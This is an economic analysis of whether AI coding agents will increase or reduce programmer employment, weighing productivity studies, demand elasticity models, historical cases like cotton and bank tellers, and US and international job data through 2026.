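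Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the April rate, AI costs over $10,000 per engineer a year. Huang's calculation leaves out this cost, which is about a tenth of the $100,000 salary it includes.

Both studies end in April 2026, so they don't cover later models, which may well help more. Earlier results are mixed. He and colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who completed roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a study of 39 developers at another company, which found no change in the developers' number of commits over two years.

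Executives often give a more striking figure, the share of code that AI writes. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. AI's share can rise without engineers producing more. If an agent writes what an engineer would otherwise have typed, and the engineer spends the time saved on checking it, output stays the same. The 75% figure therefore does not show that Google's engineers produce four times as much as before.

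### Why output rises less than coding speed

Besides writing code, programmers work out what to build, test it, review their colleagues' changes, and make new parts fit with old ones. If AI speeds up only the coding, the rest of the job limits how much more they can finish.

Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 40% of that time, or 16 hours, writing code. If AI makes the coding five times faster, it takes 3.2 hours. The other work still takes 24 hours, so the total falls to 27.2 hours. The programmer can therefore do about 1.5 times as much in a 40-hour week (40 ÷ 27.2).

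In general, if coding takes up a share *p* of the job and becomes *s* times faster, total output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*). This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Even if coding took no time at all, the programmer in the example could do only 1.67 times as much. Speeding up coding alone could triple output only if coding took up more than two-thirds of the job.

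Instant coding would triple programmers' output only if coding took up two-thirds of their work, and it usually takes up less. Dubach puts coding at 25 to 35% of the work of developing software. At 30%, instant coding would raise output by 43%. Dubach also cites data from the company Software.com, which monitored 250,000 developers and found that the median developer coded for 52 minutes a day, or about 11% of a 40-hour week. At that share, instant coding would raise output by 12%.

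The gains at Microsoft and at the company with the doubling target are about what we would expect from this calculation, which assumes that the other work takes as long as before. Agents can also write tests, look for errors and draft documentation. If they speed up these tasks too, output can rise well beyond 1.67 times. But faster coding can create more of the other work. If the programmer in the example needs four extra hours to check the agent's code, the week's work takes 31.2 hours and the gain shrinks from about 1.5 to 1.3 times.

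### Who checks the code?

This extra checking became a serious problem at the company He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle as before. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar ones without the label.

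The company coped mainly by having people check less. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%. Part of the gain in output therefore depended on accepting code that no human colleague had examined.

Whether this was a good trade depends on how many errors got through. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is reassuring, but this measure misses errors that nobody notices for months. *Vibe Coding* cites more worrying data from other companies, collected by Faros AI, which tracks 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still completing more work, but review times, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. The data have no comparison group, so some of the increase may have causes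 other than AI.

Open-source projects have a harder time, because many depend on a few volunteers and receive contributions from strangers. In 2025, new pull requests on GitHub rose by 20%, while comments on pull requests and reported problems hardly changed. According to Blockchain News's summary of a GitHub report, maintainers complain that the time needed for reviews has grown faster than the number of reviewers. Some call the volume of poor AI-written contributions "a denial of service attack on human attention", after the attacks that overwhelm a website with useless requests. Some maintainers now use AI to sort contributions and find duplicates.

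Complaints like these show how activity can rise while useful output falls, though they don't tell us how common the problem is. With an agent, a stranger can produce a plausible fix in five minutes, which GitHub records as several new commits. A maintainer may then need an hour to discover that the fix doesn't work.

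## When does higher output per programmer lead to more programmers?

Higher output per programmer leads to more programmers only if customers buy much more software when it gets cheaper. If AI triples each programmer's output, customers must buy more than three times as much software before employers need more programmers. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly purchases respond to price, but there seems to be no direct estimate of it for software.

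### Price elasticity and the Jevons paradox

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by 1%. If a shop cuts the price of salt by 1% and sells 0.2% more, the elasticity is 0.2. If an airline cuts its fares by 1% and sells 2% more seats, the elasticity is 2. Demand is elastic if this number is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

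Elasticity makes more difference when the price cut is large. If the price halves and the elasticity stays constant at 0.5, people buy 41% more of the product and their total spending on it falls by 29%. At an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as much and spend the same amount. At an elasticity of 2, they buy four times as much and spend twice as much.

People who expect AI to create programming jobs often cite the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount used. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that James Watt's more efficient steam engine had led England to burn far more coal, as the programming blog Igor's Techno Club recounts. An engine needed less coal for the same work, but steam power became so cheap that many more people used it. The software developer Willison (2024) raised the possibility that cheaper code would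 likewise increase demand for custom software so much that employers would want more engineers.

The paradox can occur only if demand is elastic. The comparison with coal is also imperfect, because Watt's engine got more work out of each ton of coal, while AI saves programmers' time partly by using a second resource, computing. Software sales could therefore rise sharply while computers do most of the extra work.

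### The break-even point

Suppose that a unit of software used to cost 1, all of it programmers' pay. With AI, the same unit takes a fraction *h* of the former human time, plus computing that costs *c*, so it now costs *h* + *c*. Suppose also that wages stay the same and that competition brings the price down to the new cost. With a constant elasticity *e*, customers then buy (*h* + *c*)⁻ᵉ times as much software as before. Each unit needs only *h* times as much human work, so employment relative to its old level is:

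*h* × (*h* + *c*)⁻ᵉ

If output per programmer triples, *h* is 1/3. With free computing and an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 1.73 times as much software, and employment falls to 58% of its old level. At an elasticity of 1, they buy three times as much and employment doesn't change. At 1.5, they buy 5.2 times as much and employment rises to 1.73 times its old level.

If computing is free, the break-even elasticity is 1 no matter how much faster programmers become. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), Boston University economist James Bessen derives the same condition for industry in general. He points out that faster progress will create jobs faster if demand is elastic and people still do part of the work.

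Computing isn't free, though. If *c* is 0.2, the price falls to 0.53 instead of 0.33. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy only 2.57 times as much, and employment falls to 0.86 of its original level. For employment to stay the same, the elasticity must be about 1.75. Computing takes 37.5% of what customers pay, so their total spending has to grow by 60% to pay for the same number of programmers.

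A *c* of 0.2 means spending $60,000 a year on computing for a programmer who earns $100,000. This is far more than most employers spend today, but close to what Huang recommends. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"*, he said a developer who earns $500,000 should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies bill for. If computing costs half as much as pay and output triples, *c* is 0.17 and the break-even elasticity is 1.58. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) gives a lower range of $500 to $2,000 a month for developers who use agents heavily. The upper end is 24% of a $100,000 salary, which makes *c* 0.08 and the break-even elasticity 1.24.

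The table gives the employment of programmers relative to its old level when each of them produces three times as much.

| Elasticity of demand | Free computing | Computing at 24% of pay | Computing at 50% of pay | Computing at 60% of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
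| Break-even elasticity | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

Huang's preferred level of spending on AI therefore makes his prediction harder to fulfil. Nvidia does well in every column except the first, because programmers now use some AI computing where they used none before, even if there are fewer of them.

As AI takes over more of the work, *h* approaches zero. If computing were free and demand elastic, employment would then grow without limit. But if computing has a fixed positive cost, the price can't fall below *c*, so sales level off while the human time in each unit keeps shrinking. Employment therefore approaches zero, no matter how elastic demand is.

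Employment may rise before it falls. With an elasticity of 2 and a *c* of 0.2, employment is 17% above its old level when a unit takes a third of the human time it used to, and it peaks at 25% above when a unit takes a fifth. It is 20% below its old level when a unit takes a twentieth of the time, and 77% below when a unit takes a hundredth. A hiring boom can therefore turn into a collapse even if customers respond to prices the same way throughout. The boom would last longer if computing also kept getting cheaper.

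In reality, wages would change too. If employers competed for scarce programmers, some of the extra demand would raise pay instead of employment, and if demand were weak, lower pay would save some jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 and 0.3 points at 4 and 8, because firms expand enough to add AI workers and keep their human ones. These elasticities are assumptions, but the simulation illustrates how an elasticity above 1 may not prevent unemployment from rising when AI does part of the extra work.

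### Why wouldn't a company hire more engineers?

A company deciding whether to hire another engineer cares about what that engineer would add, which may be far less than what its engineers produce on average. When Huang asked in Taipei why a company wouldn't want more engineers, he was looking at their total output.

Suppose a hotel group pays engineers $100,000 a year, and each completes one program a year. Its best ideas for programs are worth $400,000, $250,000, $150,000, $90,000, $60,000, $45,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $15,000. The group employs three engineers to make the first three, because the fourth is worth less than an engineer's pay.

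Now AI triples their output at no cost, so a program costs about $33,000. Six programs are worth making, and two engineers can make them. Each engineer now produces an average of almost $500,000 in value, up from $267,000. But if the group kept the third engineer, it would pay $100,000 for three more programs worth a total of $65,000.

In his question, Huang assumes that the value of extra software doesn't fall as companies make more of it. If the hotel group had six more ideas worth $50,000 each, it would want twelve programs and four engineers, and he would be right.

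In the transcript on CEOInterviews' *Jensen Huang on AI employment*, Huang says companies would "obviously" hire fewer engineers if the line on his chart of software output were flat. But employment can fall even when output rises. If total output doubles while each engineer's output triples, a third of the jobs disappear. On Huang's own figures, the same developers produce three times as much, so the extra output hasn't required more of them.

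Backlogs are good evidence for Huang's claim if they contain many programs worth slightly less than they used to cost. A company that wouldn't spend $100,000 on a program worth $90,000 will make it for $33,000. But if most of the programs in its backlog are worth only $10,000, it still won't make them. We therefore learn little about how many engineers managers would hire by asking whether they have a backlog.

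The essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* makes a stronger case. It describes software as highly price elastic, unlike food. People can only eat so much, so when machines made farming more productive, farms needed far fewer workers. But the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car contains about a hundred million lines of code. People now also make small, single-use programs that weren't worth the cost before. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) similarly expects cheaper software to make new uses worthwhile, but it leaves open whether demand will grow more than in proportion.

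In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, Schmidt (2026) agrees that people will make more software but expects fewer developers. He thinks companies lack good ideas, not developers, and that the largest new wave of software will come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who will never hire a programmer. Both he and the essay argue about demand without measuring it.

The best available data come from consumer apps, and they support Schmidt's view. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked new programs on four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's store and hardly at all on one of the others. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users.

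This is what we would expect if the most useful apps already existed. But Demirer and colleagues note that people may need time to discover the new ones. Their data also exclude software that companies make for themselves, and most software engineers work for companies outside the software industry. Such software can be useful without winning customers in an app store, for example by saving a hospital's clerks an hour a day.

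### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen explains why the same industry can gain jobs from automation for a century and then lose them. He starts from the French engineer Jules Dupuit's 1844 observation that people value different uses of a product differently. When stone gets cheaper, for example, builders start to use it in place of brick, and towns pave roads with it.

A poor family will pay a lot for its first set of clothes but will buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. When cloth is very expensive, people can afford it only for the most valuable uses, and each price cut makes many more uses worthwhile. Once cloth is cheap, people already have nearly all they want, and further cuts have little effect. Demand is elastic at first and becomes inelastic as the price falls, so employment rises and then declines.

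Cotton is his main example. Output per hour of labour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) adds that power looms cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98%, yet the number of factory weavers grew. Because each yard took only a fiftieth of the labour, the number of weavers could grow only if factories sold more than fifty times as much cloth.

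Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. At 0.02, halving the price would raise sales by about 1.4%. He estimates that the elasticity for steel fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and the elasticity for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. The American industry that weaves cotton and synthetic fabrics employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of this decline, though Bessen attributes most manufacturing job losses to technology and changing demand.

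AI will create jobs if demand for software responds to lower prices as demand for cotton cloth did in 1810, but it will destroy them if demand responds as it did in 1995. We can't tell from these three industries where software is on its curve. Programs have more varied uses than cloth, so new kinds of software might keep demand elastic for longer.

Bessen expected demand elasticities to change little over ten or twenty years, but this assumes that prices fall slowly. He estimates that productivity in cotton grew 3% a year between 1820 and 1900, and at that rate output per worker takes 37 years to triple. If AI tripled programmers' output in a few years, companies could run out of the most valuable new uses for software within a programmer's career.

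Growth in an industry's employment also doesn't protect its existing workers. Handloom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25% less in 1820, according to MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology* (2026), and their wages kept falling. The factories needed many workers but had little use for handloom weaving skills.

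### What happened to bank tellers

People often cite cash machines, a more recent example, to argue that automation doesn't destroy jobs. As American banks installed the machines, the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. According to Bessen, the remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time advising customers and selling them financial services.

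These figures imply that extra branches made up for most of the lost teller jobs but not all of them, which is a weaker claim than people often make. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, banks needed 54% more branches to employ the same number, so growth of 43% implies about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches. Nationally, teller employment stayed roughly stable between 1980 and 2010, according to Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*. Banks were also competing for market share, so they may have opened some of the branches for reasons unrelated to cash machines.

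Then mobile banking let customers bank without visiting a branch. In 2007, 36% of bank customers said a branch was their main way of banking. By 2025, only 9% did. Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, to just over 340,000, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a further 13% decline between 2025 and 2035.

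Schickling, the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, thinks AI is still in its cash machine phase, in which it automates tasks without changing how companies organise the rest of the work. He thinks fears of widespread job losses are overblown, partly because mobile banking also created jobs for security analysts and payment engineers. This is a fair point about jobs in general, but new jobs in other occupations do little to help tellers.

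For programmers, the equivalent of mobile banking would be a way for customers to get reliable software without hiring a programmer. Demand for software could then keep growing while demand for programmers fell, just as people still use banks but rarely need a teller. The break-even formula would no longer help predict employment, because customers would have a substitute for everything the programmer does.

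### Tasks and bottlenecks

The formula treats programming as a single activity that gets faster, while the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. In their models, a machine that takes over a task displaces the people who did it. But it also lowers costs, so sales grow and the remaining human tasks need more workers. New tasks that only people can do may add more jobs.

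Under this approach, automation can be worse for workers when it lowers prices only slightly. Suppose AI cuts the human time needed per unit of software to a third, but the computing costs 60% of the unit's original price. The price then falls by only 7%, and at a demand elasticity of 1.5, employment falls by 63%. If computing were free, the same cut in human time would raise employment by 73%.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) separates three effects of AI on a company's need for a given kind of worker. The company may take on more software work, which raises its need for every kind of worker. It may move tasks from one group of workers to another, for example by having senior engineers use AI for coding they once delegated. Workers may also finish their tasks faster, so the company needs fewer of them for the same work.

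The study measured the combined effect of all three at 5,414 large companies that used GitHub, by comparing companies whose contracts came up for review early with those reviewed later. A review was a convenient time to buy the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. A year after their reviews, the early companies were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than those still waiting, but their total number of technical workers had not detectably changed. So demand for software at these companies did not grow fast enough in the first year to make up for the work that AI saved. But the data end in June 2025, and a company may need more than a year to plan and approve new projects.

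Tasks that AI doesn't speed up also limit how much cheaper software becomes. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from suggestions for the next line to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions of a program). The researchers attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

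The estimated elasticity of substitution between what AI produces and the human effort that follows is 0.25. This measures how easily a company can replace one input with the other, unlike the elasticity of demand, which measures how customers respond to prices. A value as low as 0.25 means that AI-written code is a poor substitute for the people who check and release it.

Bottlenecks like these protect programmers' jobs, but they also weaken Huang's argument, because software doesn't get much cheaper. If we count releases as output, each programmer produces 30% more. If computing were free, employment would fall by 12% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 14% at 1.5. With tripled output, the changes at those elasticities were a 42% fall and a 73% rise.

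### How elastic is the demand for software?

No one seems to have directly estimated the price elasticity of demand for software in general, or of employers' demand for programmers. This is a serious gap, since these elasticities largely determine whether Huang is right. The nearest substitute is to compare the growth of software output with the growth of programmers' productivity.

Bessen (2026) finds in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that output per American software developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025. It grew by 3.9% a year until 2022 and by 6% a year after that. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so employers needed more developers. Bessen concludes that demand for software has been elastic for decades, and sees no reason why a further 50% productivity gain from AI would have a different effect.

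This is reasonable evidence that productivity growth and job growth can go together, but it doesn't show that demand is elastic. Demand for software also grew because people became richer, bought smartphones and moved their shopping and banking online. They would have wanted much more software even if its price had stayed the same.

The same growth in the number of developers is consistent with very different elasticities. Suppose output grew by 9.3% a year and productivity by 3.9%, so the number of developers grew by about 5%. If the elasticity is 1.5, falling prices account for much of the growth in output, and demand would have grown by 3.2% a year without them. If the elasticity is 0.5, demand would have grown by 7.2% a year without them.

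But the two cases lead to opposite predictions if AI triples productivity over three years and the other causes of growth continue as before. With free computing, employment would grow by about 24% a year at an elasticity of 1.5 and shrink by about 11% a year at 0.5. Even the smaller gain of 50% over three years would nearly stop employment growth at 0.5. The past growth of software jobs is therefore consistent with both Huang's prediction and its opposite.

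To tell these cases apart, economists would need to find software whose price fell for reasons unrelated to demand and measure how much more of it customers bought. Raymond and Dillon compared hiring at similar companies that got access to coding agents at different times. Economists could make the same comparison and also count the software each company commissioned.

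## Has the number of professional programmers risen or fallen?

The number of professional programmers in the United States has risen since 2022, though more slowly than before. The latest detailed official count is from May 2025. Employers advertised only a third as many programming jobs in October 2026 as at the peak in 2022, but more than in spring 2025. Employment can rise while advertised jobs fall, because advertisements measure how many people employers are looking for, not how many they already have.

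### Jobs and pay in the United States

The most detailed count comes from a survey that asks employers how many people they have in each occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the number of software developers at 1,687,890 in May 2025, 10% more than three years earlier. Over the same period, the number of computer programmers, the smaller group that writes code to other people's specifications, fell by 31%.

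| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,534,790 | 1,687,890 | +10% |
| Software testers | 196,420 | 186,740 | −5% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 97,350 | 113,330 | +16% |
| Computer programmers | 132,740 | 92,230 | −31% |
| Web developers | 88,620 | 70,190 | −21% |
| All five | 2,049,920 | 2,150,380 | +5% |

Employers may have simply retitled some of the lost programming jobs as developer jobs. But even if they had retitled all of them, this would explain only about a quarter of the growth in developers. The five occupations together gained about 100,000 jobs.

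Growth was much faster before 2022. In May 2019 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,406,870 developers and testers combined. The total rose by 23% in the next three years and by 8% in the three after that. The 23% figure may be too high, because the 2019 survey mixed an old classification of occupations with a new one. Still, the number of developers and testers has grown by 33% since 2019, compared with 6% for all jobs.

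The survey is slow to reflect change. For the May 2025 figures, the bureau combined six rounds of answers, the oldest from November 2022. It used recent payroll data to measure the size of each workplace, but relied partly on the older answers to estimate how many workers were developers. Only the last round came after Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent, in February 2025, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of coding agents from this count.

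The bureau also surveys households, and the results divide workers between the two occupations quite differently. Its *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* counts 389,000 computer programmers in the labour force, more than four times as many as employers report. This survey includes the self-employed, but they made up only 11% of computer programmers in 2023, according to the bureau's *Computer Programmers*. Most of the gap probably arises because people describe their work differently from the way their employers do, which makes the 31% fall less certain than it looks.

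Unemployment among software developers averaged 3.3% in 2025, below the 4.3% for all workers but above the 2.5% for managers and professionals, who are a fairer comparison. For web developers it was 10.6%, though that figure is from a small sample. Higgins reports that the industry association CompTIA put unemployment in tech occupations at 2.8% in October 2026, down from 3.3% in September. A drop that large in one month is probably partly statistical noise. Unemployment rates also don't count programmers who have taken other kinds of work.

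Average pay for developers rose 11%, from $132,930 in May 2022 to $148,100 in May 2025. Consumer prices rose about 10% over the same period, so developers' real pay barely increased. Median pay for computer programmers rose only from $99,700 in 2023 to $100,390 in 2025, which was a cut after inflation.

If employers had wanted many more developers than they could find, pay should have risen much faster than prices. Real pay was stable, which suggests that the supply of developers roughly kept up with demand. The market may have been a little weaker than this suggests, since average pay also rises when companies hire fewer beginners.

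Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. This is good evidence that AI had not caused the number of developers to collapse by then. It is much weaker evidence for Huang's claim that AI causes companies to hire more engineers, because the number of developers was growing faster before AI tools arrived.

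### What the official projections assume

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects that the number of software developers will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, from 1,717,800 to 1,892,600. For computer programmers the bureau projects a fall of 7%, partly because of automation, including AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?*

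The bureau has lowered its ten-year growth projection for developer jobs from 17.9% (2023 to 2033) to 15.8% (2024 to 2034). The current projection works out at 17,470 new jobs a year on average, according to Wagedex's *Software developers*, which is a third of the yearly gain between 2022 and 2025. Employers would have about 95,300 openings a year, but 82% of those would come from replacing people who retire or change occupation.

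The bureau expects demand to come from AI, robotics, connected devices and computer security. These are mostly new uses for software, so its growth projection doesn't depend on Huang's argument that each programmer will become more productive.

Both sides of the debate should be careful with these numbers, because they assume that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) describes them as a scenario rather than a forecast, and warns that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before. The bureau does adjust some occupations for AI, but only when it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. Huang and his critics disagree largely about what happens if progress is much faster, a case the projections leave out.

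The bureau's projections can go wrong quickly. In 2024 it expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 13,400 between 2023 and 2033. But its employer survey counted 109,870 in 2024 and 92,230 in May 2025, a loss of more than 17,000 in a year. Unlike the survey, the projection includes the self-employed, but that doesn't explain such a large difference in the rate of decline.

### Vacancies and hires

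The most common source for vacancies is the job site Indeed. Its index of software development job postings is set to 100 on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes the index daily on FRED as *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. IBTimes Australia reports that the index peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and stood at 78.1 in October 2026.

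Vacancies have risen 28% from their low, but they have regained only about a tenth of what they lost and remain 22% below their pre-pandemic level.

Vacancies could fall by two-thirds while employment grew because companies advertise fewer jobs when they expand more slowly and fewer people leave. Suppose a company has 100 developers, of whom 15 leave each year, and it wants to add another 15. It advertises 30 jobs. If it stops expanding, it advertises only 15. If developers also become nervous about changing jobs and only 10 leave, it advertises 10, a third as many as at first, and still has 100 developers.

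Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, described the tech sector in late 2025 as being in "low-hire, some-fire" mode, CIO Dive reports. Companies in this mode keep most of their staff but hire few new people.

Counts of job advertisements also vary by source. Extern, a firm that tracks jobs, found that live advertisements for a "software engineer" rose 25% in three months, from about 139,000 in July 2026 to about 174,000 in October. Indeed's index took seventeen months after its low to rise by about as much. Employers may have changed the titles they use, or Extern may cover different sites from Indeed. Advertisements also don't match jobs exactly, because a company can leave one online after filling the job, or use one to hire several people.

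According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, software vacancies rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while vacancies overall fell by 7%. Senior jobs made up 71% of the increase in software vacancies over the year to May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, and the two groups overlap.

Companies hire engineers to build AI products because customers and investors want AI. The AI boom created these jobs, but Huang described a different reason for hiring when he spoke in Taipei, which is that companies want more engineers when each one produces more. If investment in AI slows down, jobs that depend on the boom could disappear, while those that depend on higher productivity should survive.

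Data on hires are harder to find than data on vacancies. Large technology companies hired 25% fewer people than in 2019 but only 11% fewer engineers, according to a study by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported by InternetUA. Engineers made up 55% of new staff at the twelve largest companies in 2025, up from 46% in 2019. Early-stage start-ups hired 7% more engineers.

These figures imply that the large companies cut their hiring of everyone else by more than a third. SignalFire's analysts fairly point out that if AI were replacing programmers faster than other office workers, we would expect engineering hiring to have fallen more sharply than other hiring. However, companies that sell software and AI will naturally keep the people who build their products longer than they keep recruiters. The large companies also still hired fewer engineers than in 2019, so the finding supports the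 view that engineers are relatively safe, but not that employers want more of them than before.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

US employers cited AI as the reason for 121,401 job cuts announced between January and October 2026. The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and records the reasons employers give for cuts. These cuts were 20% of the 617,189 announced in that period and more than double the 54,836 attributed to AI in all of 2025. Technology companies announced 171,501 cuts for all reasons, more than any other industry.

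The AI figure covers every industry and occupation, so it includes customer service staff and copywriters as well as programmers. It also counts planned job cuts, which may not all happen as layoffs. A company that announces 1,000 cuts may make only 600, or may reach 1,000 partly by not replacing people who leave.

A more basic problem is that employers choose which reason to give. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 can admit the mistake or tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, which is more flattering and may raise the share price. Other employers may avoid mentioning AI because they fear bad publicity.

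Even when companies honestly attribute job cuts to AI, they can mean different things. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is". Suppose a software company dismisses 200 programmers to pay for computing capacity. It can truthfully say it cut the jobs because of AI, although no AI system is doing the programmers' work. To measure AI's effect, a researcher would have to know how many people the company would have dismissed without AI, and can't learn that from a press release.

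The monthly figures are another reason for doubt. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI systems didn't become worse at doing people's jobs in that time, but a few very large announcements may have inflated the May figure, or employers may have found it less useful to blame AI once doing so became controversial.

The layoff count can also understate AI's effect, because an employer that uses agents instead of filling twenty vacancies lays nobody off and announces nothing. IBTimes Australia reports that economists see many companies using AI to slow hiring rather than to dismiss large numbers of people. If they are right, the layoff figures would miss most of AI's effect on programmers so far.

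### Outside the United States

Huang's argument is about programmers worldwide, but the five occupations in the US table cover only about 6% of the estimated 36 million professional programmers.

Australia's figures support Huang's claim the most. The number of people working in software development there has grown by 40,000, or 25%, since just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, to around 199,000, according to a government study that Andrew Lai describes in Information Age's *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026). The study found no sign in the national figures of the difficult job market that developers complain about. Lai, who runs a government-funded centre that helps companies adopt AI, thinks a workforce can keep growing even while newcomers find it harder to get in.

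Poleg's *Software job postings across countries* compares Indeed's indexes for six countries up to August 2026. Most still had fewer software vacancies than in February 2020, with Australia the notable exception. Australian companies have access to the same AI tools as American ones, so the tools evidently don't make programming jobs decline everywhere. But one small country isn't enough to tell whether AI helped or Australia simply had a stronger economy.

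Huang was speaking in Berlin, and the job market for programmers looks much worse in Germany than in the United States. Germany's index of software job postings stood at 60.1 in August 2025, according to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in Germany*, a copy of Indeed's data. That was 40% below its level before the pandemic and slightly below the lowest point in the United States. American vacancies then recovered, but Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all German vacancies was still falling in June 2026. Germany and France were the only exceptions to the recovery among the large economies it examined.

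These figures count vacancies, so German employment could have held up as it did in the United States. Indeed's popularity also varies by country, so it is risky to compare the size of the changes closely.

None of these figures counts the staff of India's IT services firms, which write and maintain software for companies around the world. That is a large omission when the claim is about programmers worldwide. If a bank in Ohio moves the maintenance of its payment system to a supplier in Bengaluru, the US count falls and the Indian count rises, but the worldwide total may not change. AI could also bring work back to the US. If an AI agent let two new engineers in Ohio replace ten in Bengaluru, US employment would rise by two, but worldwide employment would fall by eight.

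### Why vacancies fell and partly recovered

AI didn't start the fall in vacancies. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI began to decline before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Coding agents came later. When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, there were already 35% fewer software vacancies than five years earlier, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). By then, about 98% of the fall from the peak to the May 2025 low had happened.

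**Overhiring.** During the pandemic, people worked, shopped and entertained themselves online, and companies hired as if this would continue. The Pragmatic Engineer compared software with several other fields and found that only software vacancies more than doubled by 2022, though banking came close. Software vacancies then also fell the most. Ullrich also attributes part of the weak hiring in tech to overstaffing after the pandemic.

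Overhiring explains the shape of the boom and its end very well. A company with too many developers may hire nobody until enough of them have left, so vacancies can fall below their original level for a while. But this effect should fade as people leave, and four years after the peak there were still 22% fewer software vacancies than before the pandemic. Vacancies overall were at about their pre-pandemic level in June 2026, so something else is probably keeping software vacancies down.

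**Interest rates.** The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in 2023. Higher rates hurt software companies because they often pay programmers years before customers pay them. Suppose a program costs $1 million to write and will bring in $1.3 million in five years. At an interest rate of 1%, that future income is worth $1.24 million today, so the program is worth making. At 6%, it is worth only $0.97 million, and the company would earn more by leaving its money in the bank.

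The timing of interest rate changes fits the fall in 2022, and the Federal Reserve started to cut rates in September 2024, some months before the recovery. But by June 2025 the European Central Bank had cut its main rate to 2%, well below the American rate, and Germany and France were still the two large economies where software's share of vacancies didn't recover. Cheaper borrowing may have helped, but it wasn't enough on its own.

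**Taxes.** Until 2022, US companies could deduct the whole cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they paid it. From then on, a 2017 law required them to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen if the work took place abroad. Because the first year counted as half a year, a company could deduct only 10% of the cost of US work in that year.

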